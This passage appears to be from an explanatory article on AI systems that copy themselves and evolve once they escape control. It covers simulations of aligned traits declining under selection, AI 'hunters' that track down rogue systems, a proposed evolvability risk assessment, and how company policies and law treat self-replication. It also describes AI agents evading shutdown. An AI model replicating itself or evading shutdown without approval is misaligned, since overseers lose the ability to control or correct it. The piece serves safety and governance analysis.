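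The effects of control may not last after it ends. A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that escaped AI systems would remain fairly docile, as feral dogs keep traits that people bred into their ancestors. Lo and Zhao's simulations support this only in the short term. When people stopped penalising and rewarding instances but still restored them selectively, the average aligned share stayed at 87 per cent or more for the first 50 AI generations, but selection eventually reduced it to between 20 and 48 per cent.

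In an escaped population, selection would probably not favour instances that serve people. If serving people meant that fully aligned instances left 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 generations.

### AI systems that hunt other AI systems

Boudry expects that defenders will need docile AI systems to track down feral ones. Like virus scanners, the docile systems would keep running even when their targets became scarce. Their owners could run them on fixed computers and improve them whenever a new variant got through. The ban that Boudry supports would cover any that copied themselves across the internet, and these could evolve if their copies varied.

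The hunters would still have to remove every variant faster than it copies itself. Hunters built on the same open-weight model as their targets might have the same blind spots, so defenders would do better to use several models and some ordinary scanners. The hunters would also need permission to act. A company can let a hunter delete programs on its own network, but a feral system may be running on the computer of someone who doesn't know it is there.

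### Assessments, company policies and law

Rana and Singh, who work in medical research in India, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether an AI system could start a lineage. It covers five properties:

- whether the system can start copies or new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and can be inherited
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting or fine-tuning
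- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity, survival or evasion select among the variants
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The list identifies combinations that a test of capability alone would miss. But an office assistant that saves memories, rewrites its tools, runs commands and depends on user ratings might already have four of the five. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of the ones they list are prohibitions or required safeguards, and they don't specify how much persistence or selection is too much. Regulators could start by measuring whether an agent, without human help, leaves more than one working copy of itself on average before someone removes it.

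Company policies have moved away from treating self-replication as a reason to hold back a model, according to a May 2026 account by Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer determines whether OpenAI may release a model. Companies can still test for it, as Anthropic did in experiments it reported in October 2026. In 2024, METR defined "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate threat.

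Scientists from China and Western countries set a stricter standard at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. Under the red line in their statement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement has no legal force. Because the red line concerns what systems are able to do, the open-weight models that have copied themselves in tests have arguably crossed it already.

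An introductory recital in the European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the recital does not ban self-replication or distinguish exact copying from copying with inherited changes. Rana and Singh argue that governance frameworks focused on a model's capabilities and intended use can miss the moment when a single system becomes a population that selection can change.
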